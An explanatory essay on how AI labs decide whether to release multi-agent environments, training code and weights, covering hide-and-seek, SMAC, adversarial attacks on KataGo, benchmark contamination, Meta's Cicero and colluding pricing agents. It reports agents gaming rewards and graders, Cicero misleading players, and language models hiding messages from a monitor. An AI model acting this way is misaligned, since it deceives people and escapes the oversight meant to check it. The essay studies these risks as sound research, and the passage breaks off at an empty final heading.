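# Releasing multi-agent training environments, code and agent parameters: how labs decide what to publish

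## What a lab can release from a multi-agent training project

Multi-agent training is machine learning in which two or more agents learn in the same simulated world, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. It has produced programs that beat leading human players at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. AI companies now spend heavily on simulated worlds for language models that write code and operate software. A lab finishes such a project with the simulated world, the code that trained the agents, the trained agents, and some knowledge of what those agents can do.

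The lab then has to decide which working parts to release for outsiders to run, and how much to say about the abilities of a system that outsiders may never use. It may describe an agent in detail without releasing it, or release an agent and say little about what it can do.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained agents in 2019 to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. Each agent is a simulated sphere that can move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each round, or episode, lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of it, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

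The reward is the number that agents are trained to increase. After the preparation phase, hiders receive +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. Seekers receive the opposite, and an agent that strays too far from the play area gets −10. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

Each agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent observes. In this project the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called parameters, or weights (the default model had 1.6 million). OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjusts the parameters over many episodes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agents learn through self-play, in which hiders and seekers use the same parameters and compete against each other, so when one side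 improves, the other faces a harder opponent.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to stop there, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the movement rule lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box first. OpenAI admitted in its account of the project that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. Likewise, the people who write the rules of any published environment may not know what agents can learn under them.

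### The environment as a stochastic game

Game theorists call this kind of situation a stochastic game. Several players act at once, their joint actions change the state of the world (partly by chance), and each player collects a payoff along the way. The appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* sets out the pieces, which one can collect into a single object:

$$G = \langle N,\; S,\; \{A^i\},\; T,\; \{r^i\},\; \{O^i\} \rangle$$

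- $N$ is the number of players, here two to six.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state fixes where everything is, how fast it moves, what is locked and how much time remains.
- $A^i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$: move, grab, lock.
- $T$ is the transition rule, which takes a state and everyone's actions and gives the probabilities of the next state. A physics engine called MuJoCo does most of this work.
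- $r^i$ is the reward to player $i$.
- $O^i$ is what player $i$ observes: objects in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, readings from 30 range sensors, and the preparation time left.

A full specification also needs a rule for starting positions, which OpenAI randomised.

The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase each agent's expected total reward $\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r^i_t$, where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, set at 0.998, makes later rewards count slightly less.

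The environment is everything in $G$, which programmers write before training starts. Training adds a particular $\theta$, the trained policy. A lab that publishes only $G$ therefore releases a world in which agents can learn hide-and-seek, but not the skill itself. A file with only $\theta$ holds the skill, but no one can use it without supplying observations and actions in the format the network expects. For example, when Baker and colleagues moved their agents to single-player test tasks, they had to feed the network made-up observations of absent hiders, all set to zero, to match that format.

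When a game has several learners, the seekers are in effect part of $T$ for any one hider, so the hider's problem changes whenever the seekers' parameters do. Someone who receives only the environment must therefore also produce opponents. Self-play does this, but it requires a full training run.

### What OpenAI published

The paper and a blog post with videos came out in 2019. OpenAI's public repository for the project contains the code that generates the environment, including the main game, a simpler "quadrant" version and a version with food. It also has four of the five tasks the team used to test what its agents had learned; the fifth, a counting task, is not listed. An examples folder contains several saved policies, and a script plays them back. OpenAI therefore released some trained parameters, though the repository's description doesn't include their stage of training. OpenAI has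 archived the repository and expects to make no updates.

Training code is missing from that list. The team trained its agents on *rapid*, a system for distributing training across many machines. According to OpenAI's post, the same infrastructure trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 team, and Dactyl, its robot hand. The paper gives the learning algorithm, the network layout and a table of settings, from which a capable engineer could write a substitute. Doing so would still take substantial work, and in May 2024 a user asked on the issues page of OpenAI's repository whether anyone could reproduce the training code. OpenAI did include its full distributed training code when it released Neural MMO, a game world in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each tick they stay alive, so the omission was not a fixed company policy.

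### The separate parts

The hide-and-seek release shows that "publishing the project" is several decisions. The table sets out the parts a lab can release singly.

| Part | What a recipient can do with it alone | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, without its reward | Run the world, change its rules, set new goals in it | The original goal, trained agents, a method that works |
| Reward function | See what the training favoured; score play in a rebuilt world | The world in which agents earn the reward |
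| Training code | Apply the method to other problems | The original world, the settings, the computing power |
| Settings (batch size, learning rate, degree of randomisation) | Avoid a long search when rebuilding the work | Anything that runs |
| Parameters | Run the agent through a compatible interface, or train it further | The way to produce another one |
| Records of play | Study the agents' behaviour; train an imitator | Behaviour in situations outside the records |
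| Human data | Train a model of how people play or talk | The agent's own discoveries |
| Paper | Understand the method and rebuild it with effort | Whatever details the writers left out |
| Bare statement of a result | Know that the result is possible | Any account of how |

Settings may be among the more valuable items a lab can release. With batches of 64,000 short sequences of play, OpenAI's agents reached the fourth strategy, locking away the ramps, in 34 hours and 132 million episodes. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. Randomisation also mattered. Only two of the six stages appeared in a world with one agent per team, seven boxes of fixed shape, fixed starting positions and no walls. Someone with the right code but the wrong settings could easily conclude that the published result was false.

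Records of play can partly substitute for parameters. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) released 37 small grid-world tasks together with reference policies written as ordinary programs, large datasets of those policies playing, and the random seeds that fix each test. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for the reference policy. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, scored 0.228 when prompted to reason before acting, and 0.447 after further training on 250,000 recorded examples, without any practice in the environment. On the five multi-agent tasks, however, agents that had learned by playing rather than from records scored highest (0.432).

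Human data matters for agents that must deal with people, such as Cicero, Meta's agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy. For a project like this, a lab must decide separately whether to release the code, the parameters and the records of human games. Those records may belong to the players or to the site that hosted the games, in which case the lab cannot release them without permission. Hide-and-seek did not raise this issue because its agents started from scratch and used no human data.

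The last two rows are mostly telling, but a paper with full settings and pseudocode also gives readers much of the method. The poker program Pluribus was published in roughly this way, without its code. Even a one-sentence report of success has some value to a rival, who learns that money spent on an attempt would not be wasted.

### Environments for language-model agents

A language model that works as an agent also needs a world, which has all the parts of $G$ in different forms. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions a model can take (running code, clicking, searching documents) plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated application. Builders then add tasks, each consisting of a written instruction and a grader. The grader is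 usually automatic, such as a set of software tests or a second language model that marks the work against a list of criteria.

One common kind of environment is a code repository with a bug in it, where the grader runs the tests to see whether the model has fixed the bug. Others are working copies of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal. Most of Barber and Denain's examples involve a single model, which makes them stochastic games with $N = 1$. The transition rule is running software instead of a physics engine.

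These environments go wrong in the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against cheating as the most important mark of quality, since models will look up the answer or read later versions of the repository in which somebody has already fixed the bug. The box-riding seekers in hide-and-seek also earned their reward in a way the designers had not planned. Hide-and-seek needed only a line-of-sight check, but a grader for a slide deck has to encode somebody's judgement of what makes slides good. That makes the reward function a costly product in its own right, and a lab might well withhold it while publishing the rest.

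Definitions of "environment" differ on whether it includes the reward. In the older usage of reinforcement learning, it does. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools, follows this usage in its software library, where an environment consists of a set of task inputs, a harness (the tools and sandbox around the model) and a reward function or scoring rubric. OpenEnv, a standard that partly competes with the library and partly complements it, leaves the definition of rewards to other software. When a lab announces that it has released "the environment", readers therefore have to check whether the release includes the reward function or rubric.

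### Open hubs and private sales

In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened a public hub for environments, a registry of Python packages that lets users install other people's environments like other software. Two months later the company had gathered more than 400 environments through bounties and a residency (*Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, 2025), and in 2026 it was advertising over 2,500 on its site (*Own Your Intelligence*). Both figures are the company's own counts and measure only quantity.

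Meta and Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models and data, announced OpenEnv in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). OpenEnv standardises how people package an environment and how a training program interacts with it, with commands to reset the environment, take a step in it and read its state. A committee whose members include Nvidia, Prime Intellect and the data vendor Mercor took over coordinating the project in June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). Hugging Face still warns of bugs and changing interfaces in its *OpenEnv documentation*. Its project page, *OpenEnv*, lists an environment built on the game library OpenSpiel but no trained models. People therefore share most or all of $G$ through OpenEnv, but very little $\theta$.

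Much of the trade in environments is private. Barber and Denain report contracts of six to seven figures a quarter, typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Labs also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. When Prime Intellect launched its hub (*Environments Hub*, 2025), it objected that start-ups were selling environments exclusively to a few large closed labs, and that open models would fall further behind if this continued. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in the open alternative, but the exclusive deals do exist. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five.

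Part of that premium must pay the vendor for sales it can no longer make to other labs, so the figure is at best a loose upper bound on the value labs place on secrecy. Even with exclusivity, some of the know-how in an environment can reach competitors without anyone deciding to publish it. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of American vendors that sell to Chinese labs, points out that a vendor barred from reselling one clone still brings what it learned in building it to the next customer.

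## What outsiders gain from released environments, code and parameters

Outsiders can rerun a released project with the lab's own materials to reproduce the published result, or rebuild it by writing their own code from the description. They can also look for faults in the environment, the agents or the lab's claims about them.

These uses need different parts of a release. To check a reported win rate, an outsider needs the parameters, the environment and the script that plays the matches. Checking that the training method produces such agents also takes the training code, the settings and enough computing power for the run. With OpenAI's hide-and-seek release, for example, outsiders can play back the saved policies but can't rerun the training. Rebuilding mostly takes a thorough paper, though the environment helps a lot because scores from two versions of a game may not be comparable. Anyone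 with the environment can find a flaw in its rules, but a weakness in a trained agent may appear only when somebody plays against it.

### Rerunning and rebuilding

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, measured how much shared code and data help outsiders reproduce published results. They took 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that would have required new data or special hardware, including the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven papers that came with both code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that came with data alone (33%).

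The numbers are small, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, so chance could still explain the gap. The standard was also low, since one matching experiment could be enough. For one of the six, the team had completed only one experiment out of ten. Authors who share code may also be more careful, in which case some of the difference comes from their care rather than from the code.

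A newer study, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Agents had to reproduce one chosen result from each paper, within a set tolerance and computing-time budget. The best agent for each group of papers succeeded on 41% of those with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Each agent had one attempt per paper, and failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so the low rates partly reflect agents that gave up early. The groups also contain different papers, which may differ in difficulty.

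Gundersen and colleagues were surprised to find that badly documented code did not hinder reproduction as long as the code was available, though badly documented data did. *ReproBridge* (2026) limits the finding about code. On its 1,029 tasks from 36 papers, four coding agents succeeded 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points more often with better-prepared versions of the released materials. A person with a week to work can perhaps fill gaps that stop an agent. Either way, a lab that wants others to reproduce its work has a reason to tidy its materials before publishing them.

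Rebuilding a method from its paper is slower than rerunning the released code, but it tests more. Someone who reruns the authors' code also reruns their mistakes, and the code may not do what the paper describes. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to rebuild 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and had succeeded with 162 (63.5%). The rate rose to about 85% when the original authors helped, according to *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026). A lab that can't release its code can therefore still help outsiders a good deal by answering questions. Independent work also catches inflated claims. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a study that managed to reproduce 12 neural-network methods for recommending products or media and found that simple baselines outperformed 11 of them.

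Companies often withhold code to slow down competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if the paper has enough detail for competitors to rebuild the code, withholding it delays them only a little, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This is a good argument about papers, but it has less force for a company whose main aim is to protect a product, since even a short delay may matter a lot to it.

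*Paper2Code* (2025) found official code for 19.5% of papers at three 2024 conferences, but it counted only links in abstracts. Salunkhe and colleagues also searched the full text and supplements, and found code for 77% of the 687 NeurIPS papers they could classify, and both code and weights for 33%. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied.

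### Agents that ignored the battle

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a public environment in which a team of agents, each controlling one army unit, fights units run by the game's built-in program. Each agent sees only what is near it. Researchers used SMAC's 14 scenarios to compare methods for teaching agents to cooperate with partial information, and by 2022 the best methods won almost every battle.

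Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, checked whether the agents needed that information at all. In place of ordinary policies $\pi(a \mid o)$, they trained policies of the form

$$\pi(a \mid t, i)$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps since the start and $i$ is the agent's identity number. Such an agent can't see enemies or teammates. All it can learn is a timetable of actions.

The blind agents did worse overall, but on some scenarios they won as often as agents with normal sight. They failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 scenarios. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict a trained system's estimates of future reward from the time alone. The error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of an episode.

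The cause was that SMAC always started a scenario with the same units in the same places, and little happened by chance afterwards, so a sequence of moves that won once would usually win again. The published win rates were real, but they supported a narrower claim than many readers would have taken from them.

SMACv2, the team's replacement, randomizes the units and starting positions in each battle and gives each type of unit its true attack and sight range, with a minimum attack range so that close-combat units remain playable. Agents that see only the time and their own ID number can't learn a good policy on any of its maps. The team also built a harder variant in which, at the recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, so teammates have to coordinate without a shared view.

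Ellis and colleagues needed the environment and public implementations of two standard algorithms, but not anyone's trained parameters. A paper alone would not have been enough, because readers cannot tell from a win rate whether the agents are responding to the enemy or only to the number of steps elapsed.

### Opponents trained against KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. Its developer, David Wu, published it in 2019. The project releases the program's code and parameters, along with checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) from its whole training history.

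In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this release to train adversaries, programs whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's parameters. Each adversary started with random parameters, played repeatedly against KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so the team started with early KataGo checkpoints and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. They then raised KataGo's search budget, measured in visits, which are roughly the positions it considers before each move.

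Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then attacked the patched version with a second adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones that the adversary then captured. With KataGo searching at 4,096 visits, well beyond human strength, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

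This adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins because KataGo misjudges the rings. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Other people have since used it against FineArt, whose code is closed. A lab that withholds its parameters may therefore still be exposed to attacks developed on a similar open system.

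In December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining the defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

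| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Defender's search (visits per move) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of that training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attack positions added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

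The defences helped. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks also took little computing, and finding new ones took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. But none of the defences held against an adversary trained specifically to beat it, and some of those adversaries needed only 5% or 6% of the computing used to train the defender.

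### Exploitability

Exploitability is a measure of how much an opponent can win by training specifically against a fixed policy. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\pi', \pi)$ be the average payoff to an opponent who plays policy $\pi'$ against policy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

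In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can play paper every time. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can compute the maximum, but any trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. If both sides play each colour equally often, $v$ is again 0, and a 97.3% win rate means an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.946, out of a possible 1. A failed attack shows much less, since a better one may exist.

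This kind of search is easier against a policy with published parameters. The policy is fixed, unlike an agent that is still learning, and an opponent can practise against it in private for as long as their budget allows.

Critics and attackers look for an agent's weaknesses in the same way, with the same tools. Wang and colleagues published their findings and gave Wu game records to use in training KataGo. Someone who wanted to win prize money could have trained the same adversary and kept it secret. An exploited Go agent loses a game, but high exploitability would be expensive in an agent that bids or bargains with its owner's money.

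A lab can also run this test on a system it never releases. Timbers and colleagues, whose results Wang and colleagues cite, trained an adversary against a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and won 90% of games when the replica played without search. Publication lets people with no stake in the result try too, though they may not do so. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Some searches for weaknesses don't require training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that involves no training and looks for game situations in which an already trained agent goes wrong.

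### When the test is public

Publishing a test on the web can spoil it, because the tasks and answers can end up in the training data of models that people later compare using the test. Researchers call this contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 public Python repositories. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and its repair has to pass tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the scores.

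OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

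The audit also found faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Because the sample was selected from tasks the model struggled with, 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set of 500. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of that set.

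Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". When Epoch AI runs the test, it cuts off network access and deletes everything in the code's history after the problem report. This stops a model from looking up the answer during the test but can't remove what the model learned in training.

Agents are supposed to train in a multi-agent environment, but if its test scenarios are fixed, they can memorise them, as SMAC's blind agents did. One remedy is to randomise the scenarios, as SMACv2 does. A lab can also publish the program that generates scenarios but withhold the random seeds it will use for the test. For tests based on published work, Salunkhe and colleagues propose rebuilding the test set every year from new conference papers.

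Another option is to keep part of the test secret. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, splits its 1,865 tasks among public, held-out and commercial code, according to the software company Tessl. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

That audit was possible because reviewers could read the task descriptions, the tests and the reference solutions. With a held-out set, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps it, and if a hidden test rejects correct work, the result looks like a failure of the model. Secrecy can also let entrants inflate their scores. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that, in their experience, some image-analysis teams use undisclosed processing tricks to score higher on tests with hidden answers, while the basic method those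 teams demonstrate on public data reproduces well.

A lab has to choose between a test that outsiders can check and one that models are less likely to have been trained on. It can get some of both benefits by publishing each hidden test set when a new one replaces it. Outsiders would then find the faults in each set, but only after it had been replaced.

### Researchers without a large lab's computing power

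Another argument for release is fairness. Only a few organisations can afford to train the strongest agents, and without releases nobody else can study them. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, for example, had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, or about 41 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Their first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days and their second about 2,223. If they had needed to train KataGo themselves, the first attack would have taken more than 700 times as much compute and the second nearly eight times as much.

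For this purpose, parameters are far more useful than an environment. Someone who receives only the environment still has to train the agents, and with too little computing power may never see the behaviour in question, as in the small-batch runs of hide-and-seek. Parameters are also useful to people who have no interest in training methods. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo to estimate which side controls each point on the board.

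Six years of computing on a single chip is still too much for most students, so the release only narrowed the gap. Not every release gets used, either. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at which earlier code repositories conference authors acknowledge and found that the top 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements, so a lab shouldn't assume that many people will build on its release. They also found that papers with public code get more than twice as many citations on average, but note that this is only a correlation.

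The fairness argument also doesn't require giving everyone the parameters. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with what they call gray-box access, which meant they could run KataGo's network on any position but made no direct use of its parameters. A hosted service for vetted researchers could offer the same access. It would not have been enough for all of their work, since they also looked inside the network and found a few channels in one layer that respond to rings of stones. The lab would also decide who gets an account, which may be a problem for researchers who have criticised it.

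## What harm trained agents could do in each field

The attacks on KataGo do little harm outside games of Go. A poker agent can cost people money, and agents that negotiate, set prices or break into networks could do more harm. A lab can judge the danger by looking at what the environment trains agents to do, how closely it matches the real world, and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release.

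In a stochastic game, the reward $r^i$ shows what the agents learn to achieve, but not always how they do it, as with the box-riding seekers. The transition rule $T$, the actions $A^i$ and the observations $O^i$ determine how closely the game matches the outside world. A policy that can only move, grab and lock simulated boxes has no use elsewhere, but one whose actions are English sentences can be used to talk to anybody. The balance between attackers and defenders depends on people outside the environment, so a lab can't determine it from the code.

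### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research with harmful uses will increase or reduce those harms. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their answer is only one factor in deciding whether to publish.

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the research but not to come up with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Goldilocks zone. Attackers outside it gain little, because they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and parameters help people who couldn't afford the training run.

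Defenders gain if the publication warns them of a danger they had overlooked or helps them find a remedy. But this helps only if a remedy exists and someone gets it to everyone who needs it at an affordable cost.

Flaws in software usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Somebody else would probably have found the flaw too. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker first and publish soon afterwards. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019, it called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. One of two students who rebuilt the model objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

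Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with computer security holds, because AI misuse often exploits the way people deal with one another. In one case they cite, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive a company by telephone. The attack exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A program might detect cloned voices, but it would have to listen in on ordinary calls and would raise false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems against a published detector until it misses their fakes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

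They argue from general properties and examples and don't count harms. KataGo adds some support. Its developer could distribute retrained parameters as easily as any software update, yet new adversaries still beat the retrained versions, so a weakness in a trained agent can be hard to fix even when it involves no social habit. On the other hand, the Goldilocks zone also includes defenders. A large social media company can do its own research, but a consumer group or a small regulator may depend on what others publish.

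Shevlane and Dafoe also ask researchers to ignore whether another group will soon publish the same thing. They want each lab to choose the rule it would like the whole field to follow. A lab might reply that it controls only its own releases, and that if it alone holds back, it loses something and protects nobody.

### Negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at once, and their promises aren't binding. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who didn't know it was a program. According to the team's paper, *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

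Cicero's planner predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's own. Meta trained the planner through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. A language model then writes messages to fit the planned moves, and filters discard messages that make no sense or would give too much away.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful, and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. The design gives this claim some basis, since Cicero's messages about the current turn start from the moves it intends to make. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) examined its games in *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready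 to attack. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The remark about a girlfriend was probably an imitation of human small talk, since it was of no use to the planner. The promise to England is more serious because it served the attack. Cicero keeps revising its plan as messages come in, so some of its broken promises may have matched the plan when it made them. That hardly explains a promise made after the deal with Germany. Park and colleagues picked their examples, which show that Cicero could mislead people but not how often it did. For a release decision, that ability matters more than whether the word "intentionally" applies.

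Cicero would be bad at swindling people outside Diplomacy, because its planner works only on that game's board and its messages are about armies and fleets. Its method of planning first and then writing messages to suit the plan could be applied to other negotiations. To do that, an outsider would need the paper and code more than the parameters, which Meta released under conditions. People could protect themselves by distrusting strangers who negotiate online, but they would then distrust honest strangers too.

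### Pricing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In their main experiment, two firms sell similar products. In each round, each firm's program sees both prices from the round before and picks one of 15 prices, so there are only 225 situations to learn about. The program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run profit it expects from charging price $a$ in situation $s$, and updates one entry after every round:

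$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit it has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, and $\delta$, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs have no way to send messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

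where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if one owner set both prices. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices could just mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the team forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The test showed that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both raised their prices back to the old level.

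Punishment makes collusion profitable. Suppose that a firm earns 10 per round while both prices stay high, 15 in the round in which it undercuts, and 5 per round in the price war that follows. If the war never ends, keeping the price high is worth $10/(1-\delta)$, and undercutting is worth $15 + 5\delta/(1-\delta)$. With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$, keeping the price high is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 110. The programs' punishments were temporary, which shrinks the gap, but they discourage undercutting in the same way.

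The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and the agents took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would last nearly 1,400 years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, also points out that many theoretical results on multi-agent learning make the unrealistic assumption that the other agents learn in much the same way.

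Some evidence does come from real markets, where many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. The survey cites research in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, so these figures are less direct than a laboratory result.

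A public market simulator with trained pricing agents would save a firm the time needed to train its own. Firms learned little from the study itself, because its learning rule had been in textbooks for decades, but competition authorities got a warning and a test they could adapt. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publishing the study probably favoured defenders. The authorities' remedies are weak, though, because existing law may not cover collusion between programs that never communicate.

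### The same skills serve cooperation and collusion

The pricing programs cooperated well, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes several skills that can be used for both good and harm. An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Understanding what others think and feel makes it easier both to help and to manipulate them. Groups need some way to punish members who break their norms, but extortionists also rely on punishment. The foundation sees no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, which differ in whether the arrangement harms someone outside it.

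A lab therefore can't train agents to cooperate and then remove their ability to collude. Monitoring their messages may not be enough either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which one language model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, without being trained to do so. Both models are now old, and success on one assigned task doesn't show that models would hide messages unprompted. But it is concerning that the more capable model did better, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that more capable models collaborated more successfully in malicious scenarios.

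Several AI safety methods also rely on one AI system checking another, and would fail if the two colluded. The foundation advises researchers to ask safety-minded colleagues before publishing risky work on cooperation, and to err on the side of caution, since publication is often irreversible.

### Simulated social networks

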